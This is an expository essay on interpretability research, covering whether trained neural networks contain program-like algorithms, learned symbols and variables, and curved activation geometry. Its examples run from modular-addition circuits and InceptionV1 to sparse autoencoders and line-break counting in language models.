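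As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, the networks they trained switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and some may have been hybrids. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that got every validation pair right had placed the numbers on clean circles, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those for later work. Their threshold for a clean circle was strict, but the well-understood algorithms clearly don't cover every network that solves the task.

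*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the clock and the pizza have more in common than they seem to, and describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, the remainders of a number after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors this way, but a neuron can still respond to roughly evenly spaced numbers. In one pizza network, neurons that respond strongly to a number also respond strongly to the numbers four places away. Several groups of neurons with different spacings together narrow down the answer.

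*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a geometric version of the same idea. Each input is an angle, so the possible pairs of inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the answers lie on a circle. The clock and the pizza would then be two ways of splitting the same map from the torus to the circle into steps.

Whether these networks learned one program or two depends on how much detail the description includes. This matters for Furman's hypothesis because he identifies a program with its mechanism, not just its inputs and outputs. He admits that there is no agreed way to say where one program ends and another begins. Weights vary continuously, so one can gradually change a network from running one program to running another without crossing any obvious boundary. This problem may arise in practice, since some networks may be hybrids of clock and pizza.

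Researchers have extended the analysis to other tasks with mixed success. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied it to other group operations, such as combining rearrangements of a set of objects. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found other kinds of modular arithmetic harder to analyse exactly, because some have no known formula to look for.

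### Circuits in an image network

The best-known earlier example comes from a more practical network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues looked for images that strongly activated each unit, then examined the weights between layers to see which earlier units fed into it.

Units in the first layers responded to edges and patches of texture, and those in later layers responded to curves and then to parts of objects. One unit responded to dog heads, and its strong incoming connections came from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car unit took input from units for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network used the same edge detectors for many different objects, much as a programmer calls one function from several places.

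Furman reads these circuits as programs, and the reuse of parts fits this view. But the evidence is less complete than for modular addition. Nobody has an exact formula for recognising a dog, so researchers can't replace the units with the right equations and check that the network still works. A list of strong connections also doesn't show that the many weak ones are unimportant. If the weak ones together affect the result, the unit has far more than a few inputs, and the comparison with a program is weaker. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem in their models for Python code by forcing most of the weights to zero.

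### Whether the claim is trivial

A commenter who had done a doctorate in a program-synthesis lab objected that the essay had little content, because programs are functions, so any search for a function that fits some data is a search for a program, even fitting a straight line. Furman agreed, but said he was making a further claim, that training deep networks tends to find compact, compositional functions even though most functions that fit the training data would fail on new data. Someone who fits a line has chosen a narrow family of functions in advance, whereas deep networks can represent almost any function that a computer can compute efficiently.

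This answers the charge of triviality. The commenter then said he would expect networks to find fairly simple solutions anyway, though not the simplest, with many odd connections between their parts. This hypothesis is weaker than Furman's, and the evidence from trained networks fits it at least as well.

Another commenter in the discussion of *Deep learning as program synthesis* pointed out that a network together with its weights is already a program, and that all networks of one design have the same length, so a preference for short programs would not seem to favor any of them. Furman answers that an "effective program" lies between the weights and the function. If many neurons duplicate one another or never activate, this effective program is much smaller than the full set of weights.

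He also argues that it isn't enough to say that training prefers simple functions, because gradient descent depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. In the toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function but learn differently. Suppose the right answer for an input of 1 changes from 1 to 2, and each network takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.01. The first network's output moves from 1 to 1.04, while the second's moves from 1 to 3.00.

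That explains why the middle level matters but doesn't define the level. Without a way to measure the length of an effective program, it is hard to test whether training prefers short ones. The argument could also become circular, as Furman acknowledges, if "simple" comes to mean whatever networks learn easily.

The two meanings differ for some tasks. A very short program can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd. But according to one commenter, a network takes close to n^k steps to learn the parity of k bits hidden among n. That is about 125,000 steps for 3 bits out of 50, and about 10^17 for 10 bits out of 50. The same commenter recalled an experiment in which networks had to find the parity of the answers to k simple image problems. The networks stopped learning at about k = 4, but reached about k = 20 when training also rewarded the intermediate answers.

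Furman agrees that gradient descent differs from the ideal learner here. A long parity is hard to learn because getting some of the pieces right barely reduces the loss until the rest are in place. Whether training finds a compact program seems to depend on both the program's length and whether training can build it in stages that each reduce the loss.

### Messy networks and the microprocessor argument

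Most trained networks don't look like programs inside. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers who try to trace how a large language model produces an answer can usually explain only a small part of the process. If training generally finds programs, one might expect them to be easier to see.

Furman answers with an analogy from neuroscience. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used neuroscience methods to study the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran early Atari games. They measured the voltage of each transistor, and disabled transistors one at a time to see which games stopped working. The results revealed little about how the chip works. One transistor may help to keep the score, draw a character and play a sound, so it has no single role in the game. The program exists at a different level, in instructions and variables, so a researcher who looks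 only at transistors will find a mess.

The analogy shows that a network with a messy interior could still contain a program, but not that it does. We know the microprocessor runs programs only because we know people designed it to. A network that had merely fitted a very complicated surface could look just as messy. Furman accepts that the clean examples can't settle how common programs are.

He thinks that the clean cases are unusual only because they are easy to read, and that strong constraints, such as the heavy weight decay in the addition experiment, forced the program into a readable form. But the network trained without regularisation in that experiment never learned the general method, so the constraint helped to produce the program as well as making it readable. Networks trained under weaker constraints might learn solutions that are less like programs, and the microprocessor analogy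 gives no reason to expect otherwise.

For broader support, Furman cites the failure of networks to generalise from shuffled labels. He argues that a short program exists for the real labels, whereas random ones need a lookup table. Chollet explained the same failure by the data manifold, so the result doesn't favour either explanation. A better test would be a task that has a short program but no smooth surface for the network to follow, or the reverse.

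Furman also points out that networks of different designs often develop similar internal representations. He takes this as a sign that they are converging on a small set of good programs, but the similarity could equally reflect the shape of the data. On modular addition, where we can check the mechanism directly, small design changes led networks to solutions different enough that researchers at first described them as separate algorithms.

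## Whether networks form symbols and variables

The network that adds modulo 113 runs an algorithm on angles and needs no discrete symbols. A stronger claim is that networks learn symbols that work like variables in algebra, so that a rule still applies when a familiar item appears in a role that is new for it.

### The argument from systematicity

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought must operate on symbols. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that it is not a coincidence. A symbol system explains it easily, because both sentences combine the same symbols by the same rules.

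A network's design doesn't guarantee this. A network with a separate unit for each whole sentence could respond correctly to the first sentence and fail on the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without structured symbols can't explain systematicity, and that if a network does have them, the symbols provide the explanation and the network is only the hardware that runs them.

A network might handle both sentences because it learned to do so from its training data. That explanation would be enough for an engineer, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why the two abilities have to go together.

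### Binding a word to its role

In practice, a network also has to attach each word to its place in the sentence, a difficulty cognitive scientists call the binding problem. The simplest way to represent a sentence as a vector is to add up the vectors of its words, but then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector.

Paul Smolensky's solution, which he set out in full in 1990, gives one vector to each word (the filler) and another to each position (the role). Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role produces a small matrix, called the outer product or tensor product. Adding the matrices gives the representation of the whole. Here is a case with two dimensions, leaving out the verb:

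```
cats = (1, 2)        subject = (0.6,  0.8)
dogs = (3, 1)        object  = (0.8, −0.6)

cats ⊗ subject       dogs ⊗ object        sum

  0.6   0.8            2.4  −1.8          3  −1
  1.2   1.6            0.8  −0.6          2   1
```

Multiplying the sum by the subject vector recovers the subject. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Multiplying the sum by the object vector gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. Swapping the two animals produces a different matrix, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4).

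The recovery is exact because the role vectors are perpendicular and have length one. If they were not perpendicular, multiplying by the subject vector would return cats plus a fraction of dogs. A corrected readout vector can remove that fraction as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others. Three role vectors in two dimensions cannot meet this condition, so recovery becomes approximate.

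Vectors can therefore hold structured combinations of symbols. But every entry in the sum depends on both words, so it isn't obvious that either word has a separate effect on what the network does next. The construction also doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such vectors.

### Built in or learned

By 2022, the dispute was largely about whether symbols have to be built into a network. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that networks can learn to manipulate symbols from examples. They admitted that the systems of the time were unreliable. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle, or put the harness on the squirrel. These are failures of binding, in which the right properties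 are attached to the wrong things. Browning and LeCun thought further training could overcome these failures, and they accused the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus of treating them as insurmountable.

Marcus replied in Noema that he had never ruled out learning, and that in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* he had called it unlikely, but not impossible, that symbol manipulation is learned. He argued that a network that has learned to use symbols is still a hybrid of the two approaches, because how a system arises is a separate question from how it works. He doubted that the networks of 2022 had learned to use symbols, and mentioned as evidence that Minerva, a language model for mathematics, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Human infants, by contrast, had generalised abstract patterns to new sounds in his laboratory's experiments.

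Marcus is right that a symbol a network learns is still a symbol. The remaining disagreement is an empirical one about what trained networks contain. Researchers have since tested networks with the kind of pattern that Marcus's laboratory used on infants.

### Variables in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. Under the ABA rule, for example, "cup moon cup" and "tree shoe tree" were followed by "lamp fish", and the correct next word was "lamp". If the examples followed the ABB rule instead, repeating the second word, the answer would be "fish". The words were random, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. The model got 95% of the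 prompts right.

The explanation involves attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side in each layer. At each position, a head compares a vector called a query with a key from each position so far. It then adds up vectors called values, giving most weight to the positions whose keys match best. Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of head that work in sequence:

| Kind of head | Layers | What it computes | In the example |
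|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | The role of each example's last word | "cup" and "tree" both count as A |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | The role that should come next | A |
| Retrieval | Late | The word with that role in the unfinished example | "lamp" |

In a symbol abstraction head, the keys and queries encode each word's identity, so the second "cup" matches the first. According to the hypothesis, the values encode only a word's place within its example. The head's output then means roughly "same as the first word", whatever that word was.

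To test this, Yang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another, a method called patching. They built pairs of prompts like these:

```
ABA:  cup moon cup  /  tree shoe tree  /  lamp fish  →  lamp
ABB:  moon cup cup  /  shoe tree tree  /  fish lamp  →  lamp
```

Both prompts have the same right answer and their examples end in the same words, but "cup" and "tree" have role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. Copying the activations at those words from the second prompt into the first should change nothing if they encode only the identity of the words. If they encode the role, the model should apply the ABB rule to "lamp fish" and favour "fish", which is the right answer to neither prompt. Patching a small set of early heads did move the model's scores towards "fish". The researchers identified the symbolic induction heads in the same way, by patching at the last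 position of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule fixed and swapped the last two words.

Ablation showed that the model relied on these heads. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost all the heads were gone. The samples were small, with 20 prompts for patching and another 20 for ablation.

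The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with those of ordinary induction heads, but 0.82 with those of heads that produce function vectors, which represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. This overlap is a reason for caution. A rule that works on symbols shouldn't depend on how the prompt separates its words, but *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that interventions on function vectors can change what a model does without carrying over to other input formats.

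The variables are also not fully abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as approximate. In this task, role A always goes to the first word, so "A" could simply mean "copy the first word". Even then, A would be a variable in a modest sense, because the same instruction works for any word, but the experiment doesn't involve combining or nesting rules as algebra does.

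### When training produces variables

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task, with one complete example in each prompt. Webb also worked on the Llama study. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, but not the other two kinds. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces of the activations. A rotation that depended on the rule then moved the correct word into the subspace that determines the output.

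Li and Webb measured how much a network relied on abstract roles by editing its activations. At the example's last word, they subtracted the average activation for one rule and added the other rule's average. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the other rule's answer.

With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, the network answered new prompts correctly, but the flip rate was only 5%. It used some statistical method that didn't need separate roles. With ten rules the flip rate was 95%, and with two rules and at least 500 words it was close to 100%. So correct answers to new prompts don't show that a network uses variables.

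When the researchers trained the small-vocabulary networks for much longer, the flip rate rose sharply, similar to the rise of the trigonometric method in the modular-addition network. The training here used dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout randomly switches off activations and also discourages fragile solutions.

Li and Webb also ran an experiment close to the situation that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. During training, some words appeared only as A and others only as B, and the test reversed these roles. When every word had a fixed role in training, networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed the test, but networks with larger vocabularies passed. Their success with words in new roles is good evidence of a variable, at least for these two rules.

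The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Removing transformer features that seem helpful for symbols left flip rates between about 90% and 100%. A plain network with no attention also reached 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy. Nobody yet knows how that network carries out the rule. A high flip rate shows that the network keeps the rule separate enough from the words to be swapped, but not what the network does with the rule afterwards.

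The result counts against the idea that a network needs built-in mechanisms for symbols. It also partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn by identifying conditions under which training produces the two abilities together. But the networks were trained on up to millions of prompts for a pattern that infants generalise after much less experience, and Marcus's case for built-in structure rests partly on this efficiency.

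### Tensor products in trained networks

In 1990, Smolensky thought that the learning methods of the time were too weak for networks to learn to represent language. He is also a co-author of a recent test of whether modern networks have learned tensor products without anyone designing them to. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted an equation of this form to networks' activations:

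```
W (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b
```

The f's and r's are vectors for fillers and roles. W is a matrix that can stretch and rotate the result, and b is a fixed shift. The researchers chose the roles, and training found the values in the vectors, W and b. The researchers then replaced the network's activations with the equation's output and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer.

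The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. The equation worked almost perfectly for networks of four designs when its roles counted each letter's position from both ends. That scheme had 21 roles, yet it did better than one with 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours, so the number of adjustable values alone doesn't explain the fit. A scheme that ignored order failed on all three tasks but worked for networks that only had to sort letters alphabetically. The networks seem to have encoded order when the task required it.

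McCoy and colleagues then tested the open language model GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, Python code and three ways of rewriting sentences. In every layer, they replaced the activations for the changing parts of the input. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

They also edited single bindings. In −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role. This should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this sort worked 98% of the time. They could also move the word "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. Accuracy averaged 90% over 31 types of edit. This addresses the worry that the parts of a tensor product might have no separate effects. Each edit changed every number in the affected vectors, so counting zeros would miss the structure here too.

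To check that the model doesn't store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations, such as the letter C in third place, out of the data used to fit the equation. They then tested the equation on those combinations. For nearly all the networks, it did better than it could have if the combinations were unrelated. The exceptions were one of the small transformers and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

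However, the networks themselves had seen those combinations in training. The test shows that their activations follow a regular scheme, not that they can handle combinations they have never seen. Earlier networks often couldn't. In Kim and Linzen's 2020 experiments, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build regular representations only for the combinations it sees in training. If so, a network can have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded without the ability to handle new combinations, which that structure was supposed to explain.

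McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are approximately symbolic. For their most interesting evidence, they trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at the final full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, this network got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from the real activations, but 96% from the equation's cleaner version, which it had never seen in training. Apparently the network had learned to rely on a pattern that the language model produces only imperfectly. The equation describes how the model stores the parts of a problem, but not how it works out the answer. The heads that Yang and colleagues found partly show how a model does that, but only for a much simpler task.

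### Concepts as interactions between inputs

"Symbolic" can also refer to a description that researchers extract from a network after training. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies that combine symbols with deep learning, 79 of which extract rules or similar descriptions. These descriptions may not match what happens inside the network.

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has one of the more precise versions. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, define a concept as an interaction among parts of an input. Let v(T) be the network's output when only the parts in the set T are visible and the rest are masked. The interaction of a set S is

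```
I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),   summed over every T inside S
```

where |S| is the number of parts in S. Their example is the phrase "green hand", which can mean a beginner. Suppose a network's score for "beginner" is 1 when both words are visible and 0 otherwise. Each word alone then has an interaction of 0, and the pair has

```
I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)
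               = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1
```

The formula isolates an AND effect, which appears only when both words are present. The interactions of all subsets always add up to the network's full output.

An input with n parts has 2^n subsets, so it has 2^n possible interactions. Li and Zhang measured these interactions in networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, and found that most were close to zero. Only about 20 to 80 per input were larger than 5% of the strongest one. For an input with ten parts, that is at most 8% of the 1,024 possible interactions. Li and Zhang argue that explaining an output with a few explicit items is characteristic of symbols.

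Li and Zhang raise the objection that I(S) may be only a mathematical transformation, since the interactions add up to the output for any function, including a table of random numbers. They reply that a mere transformation would not give the same concepts repeatedly. They tested whether the large interactions recur across inputs of the same class and across networks trained for the same task, and whether they consistently favour one class. In a network that classifies shapes, for example, the combination of a motorbike's light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score on all five motorbikes they show. They report such regularities in most of their experiments but say they can't prove that the regularities must arise.

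This reply shows that the interactions aren't noise, but not that they are symbols. I(S) depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function have the same interactions, whatever happens inside them. Networks that have learned the same task well should therefore share many interactions, whether or not those interactions are symbols.

Sparsity is also weak evidence, because simple functions without symbols are sparse too. If a score is a sum of effects from single parts and pairs of parts, an input with ten parts has at most 56 non-zero interactions, well within the range Li and Zhang found. A smooth fit to the data could easily be close to such a sum. Some simple logical rules, however, are not sparse. If the score is 1 when at least one of ten words is present and 0 otherwise, all 1,023 non-empty subsets have an interaction of 1 or −1. Li and Zhang can describe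 that rule compactly by adding a term for OR, and they use such terms to make their results sparser. But then the number of zeros depends on which terms the researchers allow, much as the number of zeros in a weight matrix can depend on the choice of axes.

Masking also produces inputs unlike the training data. For the three-dimensional shapes, hiding a part means moving its points to the centre of the object. The interactions therefore partly reflect how the network responds to unrealistic inputs.

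Even a perfectly reliable interaction between "green" and "hand" applies only to those two words. The ABA rule applies to any pair of words, so a list of interactions would need a new entry for each pair to capture it.

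## Curved representations as the data structures of learned algorithms

The network that adds modulo 113 applies its rule to points on a circle. Some researchers think networks generally work this way, with activations that lie on curves and surfaces and algorithms that rotate, combine and compare points on them. If they are right, the manifold view and the program view describe the same network at two levels.

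Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, claims in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks". The series of posts began in May with *The World Inside Neural Networks*, which draws an analogy with ordinary software, where data structures hold information and operations turn old structures into new ones. Studying a network without knowing about its geometric structures would be like working out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are.

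A plot can show that activations lie on a curve, but not that the network uses the curve. To find out whether it does, researchers have to move the activations and see what happens to the output.

### A car on a curve

Mountain car is a simulated task in which a car sits between two hills. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next picture from the current picture and a random action, such as accelerating left or right. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns each picture into 64 numbers, called activations. For pictures of the car at different positions, the activations formed a thin curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

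The researchers fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for successive car positions. When they replaced the encoder's output with points along this curve, the predicted car moved smoothly up the hill. When they followed a straight line between the same two endpoints, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its final position. Some straight lines also cross a distant part of the curve, and in Goodfire's demonstration the car then jumps to the position represented by that part.

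The straight path leaves the curve, much as averaging the front and back views of an object gives a double exposure.

The decoded pictures are good evidence that the network reads the car's position from the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also report that the geometry of the network's behaviour matches that of its activations, but this is weaker evidence for this task. They calculated "behaviour" from the distances between an activation and the average activations for each position, which guaranteed some agreement.

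The curve isn't an exact map of the track either, because it closes on itself. The activations for when the car is at the left wall are close to those for when it is near the goal on the right. These two places are far apart on the track, but both look distinctive.

### Counting characters on a curve

Predicting line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width is a harder case. It requires the number of characters on the current line, the maximum width and the length of the next word, none of which is explicit in a language model's input. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this task. When they gave it prose wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

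The researchers averaged the model's early activations for every count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variation. The model represents line width on a similar curve. To compare the two, an attention head rotates the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The query for the current position then matches the key at the previous line break when the line is nearly full.

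A simplified version shows why this needs a curve. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would keep growing with the count, with no peak near the end of the line. Suppose instead that a count or width of n sits at an angle of 2n degrees on a circle, and the head rotates every count forward by 10 degrees. The match then peaks at a count of 45 for a width of 50 and at 75 for a width of 80, so one rotation works for every width.

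One circle gives only a broad peak, as one frequency did in the modular-addition network. Adding faster circles sharpens the peak but also raises the scores of some wrong counts. Gurnee and colleagues found similar faint secondary peaks in the real model, which they attribute to the need to keep many values distinct in few dimensions.

One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

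Several interventions support this account:

- Deleting the six-dimensional space that holds the count had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break.
- In a prompt with 42 characters on its last line, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed the model's decision about the line break.
- Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose distracted the counting heads and disrupted the prediction. The researchers tried this because the heads also respond to "@@" in records of code changes, where it can mark a new place to start counting. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only moderate effects.

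The last result is especially persuasive because the researchers used the mechanism to find an error that they had no reason to expect from the model's normal behaviour.

The counting is approximate. Heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and adjust for unusually long or short ones. Probes, simple readouts that researchers train on activations, recovered the count with a typical error of about five characters. Like the small model that closes brackets in Python code, Haiku runs a program on an approximate quantity rather than a whole number. Gurnee and colleagues leave some steps unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

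### Why months form a circle

The circle of months has a simpler origin. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. They then studied how this affects word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from such counts alone. The product of two words' vectors approximates a score that is positive when the words appear together more often than by chance and negative when they appear together less often.

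Four seasons with made-up scores show the effect:

```
          spring  summer  autumn  winter      vector
spring       1       0      −1       0       ( 1,  0)
summer       0       1       0      −1       ( 0,  1)
autumn      −1       0       1       0       (−1,  0)
winter       0      −1       0       1       ( 0, −1)
```

Each score depends only on how far apart the seasons are. The vectors on the right reproduce every score exactly and lie on a circle in seasonal order. Real scores for twelve months give a circle plus smaller, faster waves, which appear as ripples.

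Karkada and colleagues also deleted all the scores for pairs of months from statistics for English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because the use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also depends on the season. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order. The mathematics applies strictly to word-embedding models. Context also matters in language models, where the circle becomes cleaner in later layers when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

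*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. In one example, the learned vectors for musical chords reproduce the circle of fifths.

This explanation weakens one possible argument for the algorithmic view. Word-embedding models also have the circle, though they don't answer questions about dates. Finding the circle in a language model is therefore evidence about its training text, but doesn't show whether the model calculates with the circle.

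### Whether the arithmetic uses the circle

Wurgaft and colleagues asked the open language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a loop through the seven averages. When they moved an activation along the loop, the most probable answer passed through the days in order. When they moved it along a straight path, the most probable answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more probable than any day. By the researchers' measure, outputs along the curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than outputs along straight paths did, averaged over days, months, letters and ages.

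Part of this success follows from the method. A path along the loop from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to give those answers. The reverse test is more informative. The researchers chose a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the loop. The paths they found followed the loop more closely than a straight line did, though the match was only moderate for ages.

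These experiments show that the circle affects the answer, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested this in the same model in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) and found that the model doesn't work this way. For "six months after August", Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

The main evidence comes from patching experiments in which Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary sums. When the activations came from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The transfers gave the predicted sum, with or without the extra hundred, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a month question, produced February. When the model answered a month question wrongly, it had often computed the right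 sum but failed to convert it to a month.

The model does the addition in layer 18. At the position where the model gives its answer, the researchers couldn't reliably find the circle of months or days before layers 22 to 25. Wurgaft and colleagues steered in layer 28, so they were probably changing an answer the model had already computed.

The addition still uses circles, but different ones. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and some larger numbers, with one circle for each. To add 8 and 6, it adds the remainders separately. On the circle for 5, for example, 8 and 6 have remainders 3 and 1, which add up to 4, the remainder of 14. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, that add remainders this way for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

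Changing positions on these circles changed the month the model gave. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which suggests other parts of the network also contribute. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a similar method for ordinary addition in three language models, according to IAIFI, an AI and physics research institute. Their work, which is independent of Goodfire's, supports the idea that language models calculate with curves. But researchers can't tell from the shape of a concept which curve the model uses or what it uses it for.

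### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Many researchers instead think of features as straight directions, as in the account of superposition. On this view, called the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of vectors along a few directions, and the length of each vector gives the strength of a concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to find these directions. It converts an activation x into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

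```
z = ReLU(xW)        rebuilt x = zD
```

Each row of D is a direction, called a feature, and the corresponding entry in z gives how much of that direction to add. Training makes the rebuilt activation accurate while keeping most entries of z at zero. Researchers impose this sparsity on their description of the activations, so it is not evidence about the network's own weights.

This objective penalizes the number of features active at once, not the total number needed for the whole curve, so nothing in it prevents training from assigning separate features to different parts of the curve.

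Goodfire describes a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is near one end, "car" is further along, and "wire" is near the other end. The SAE used 23 features to rebuild this curve. The features' automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", terms for statistical correlation, Norway, and the names for parties in legal opinions. Someone reading these labels would be unlikely to guess that the curve is about rhyme.

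Some of the confusion may come from the automatic labels given to features. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the line-length study on open models, reports that these labels often fail to describe what a feature does in counting.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined the problem more systematically in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, first using artificial data made from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. When an SAE could use about four features at a time, small groups of shared features captured whole shapes, much as two axes can locate every point on a map. With fewer features, the SAE broke the shapes into pieces, which the researchers call shattering. With many more, it used redundant, overlapping features, which they call dilution.

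They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. On the curve for years, for example, some features respond to a particular final digit, so they activate every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. These features are meaningful because people write years in digits, but no single feature shows the order of the years.

Bhalla and colleagues recovered some curves by grouping features by whether they tended to be active together or separately. The grouping also revealed a curve they hadn't been looking for, which represents measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They call the method a workaround because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct. They are also cautious about the word "manifold", calling it "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

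### Directions or curves

Goodfire doesn't reject directions altogether. Its *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls them a useful tool for breaking down activations, and the opening post notes that "linear" has several definitions, some of which allow curved geometry.

The line-length study supports directions more strongly. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten features, with two or three active at a time, closely reconstruct the curve of character counts. They regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. In practice the features came first, because the team's early attempts to find the mechanism without them had made little progress.

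Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs can divide a curve in many equally valid ways, which would explain why features differ between training runs. But for character counts, dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, with some extra splitting by line width. Gurnee and colleagues accept that describing a curve in small pieces makes the account needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax".

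A linear probe, or straight-line readout, recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. This does not settle the dispute, because a linear probe can also read a position from a curve made of waves, as Karkada and colleagues show. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight ramp, and each faster wave improves the fit.

The steering experiments count against a single direction that means "later in the week", but not against a separate direction for each day. If each day had its own direction, a straight path from Monday to Thursday would mix those two days and skip the ones between, which is roughly what happened. The curve also explains why Monday's activation is more like Tuesday's than Thursday's, which seven separate directions don't explain. Curves make some operations much simpler to describe, such as the single rotation that compares every count with every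 width. For many activations, both descriptions are probably accurate, and the better one is whichever makes the computation easier to follow.

### Curves in the network and curves in the data

Chollet's argument is about the surface the inputs lie on. A curve in the activations need not be a copy of that surface, but in the mountain car task it might be. The pictures differ mainly in the car's position, so they already form a curve in pixel space, and the encoder may only reshape it. The experiment therefore fits Chollet's view as well as Goodfire's.

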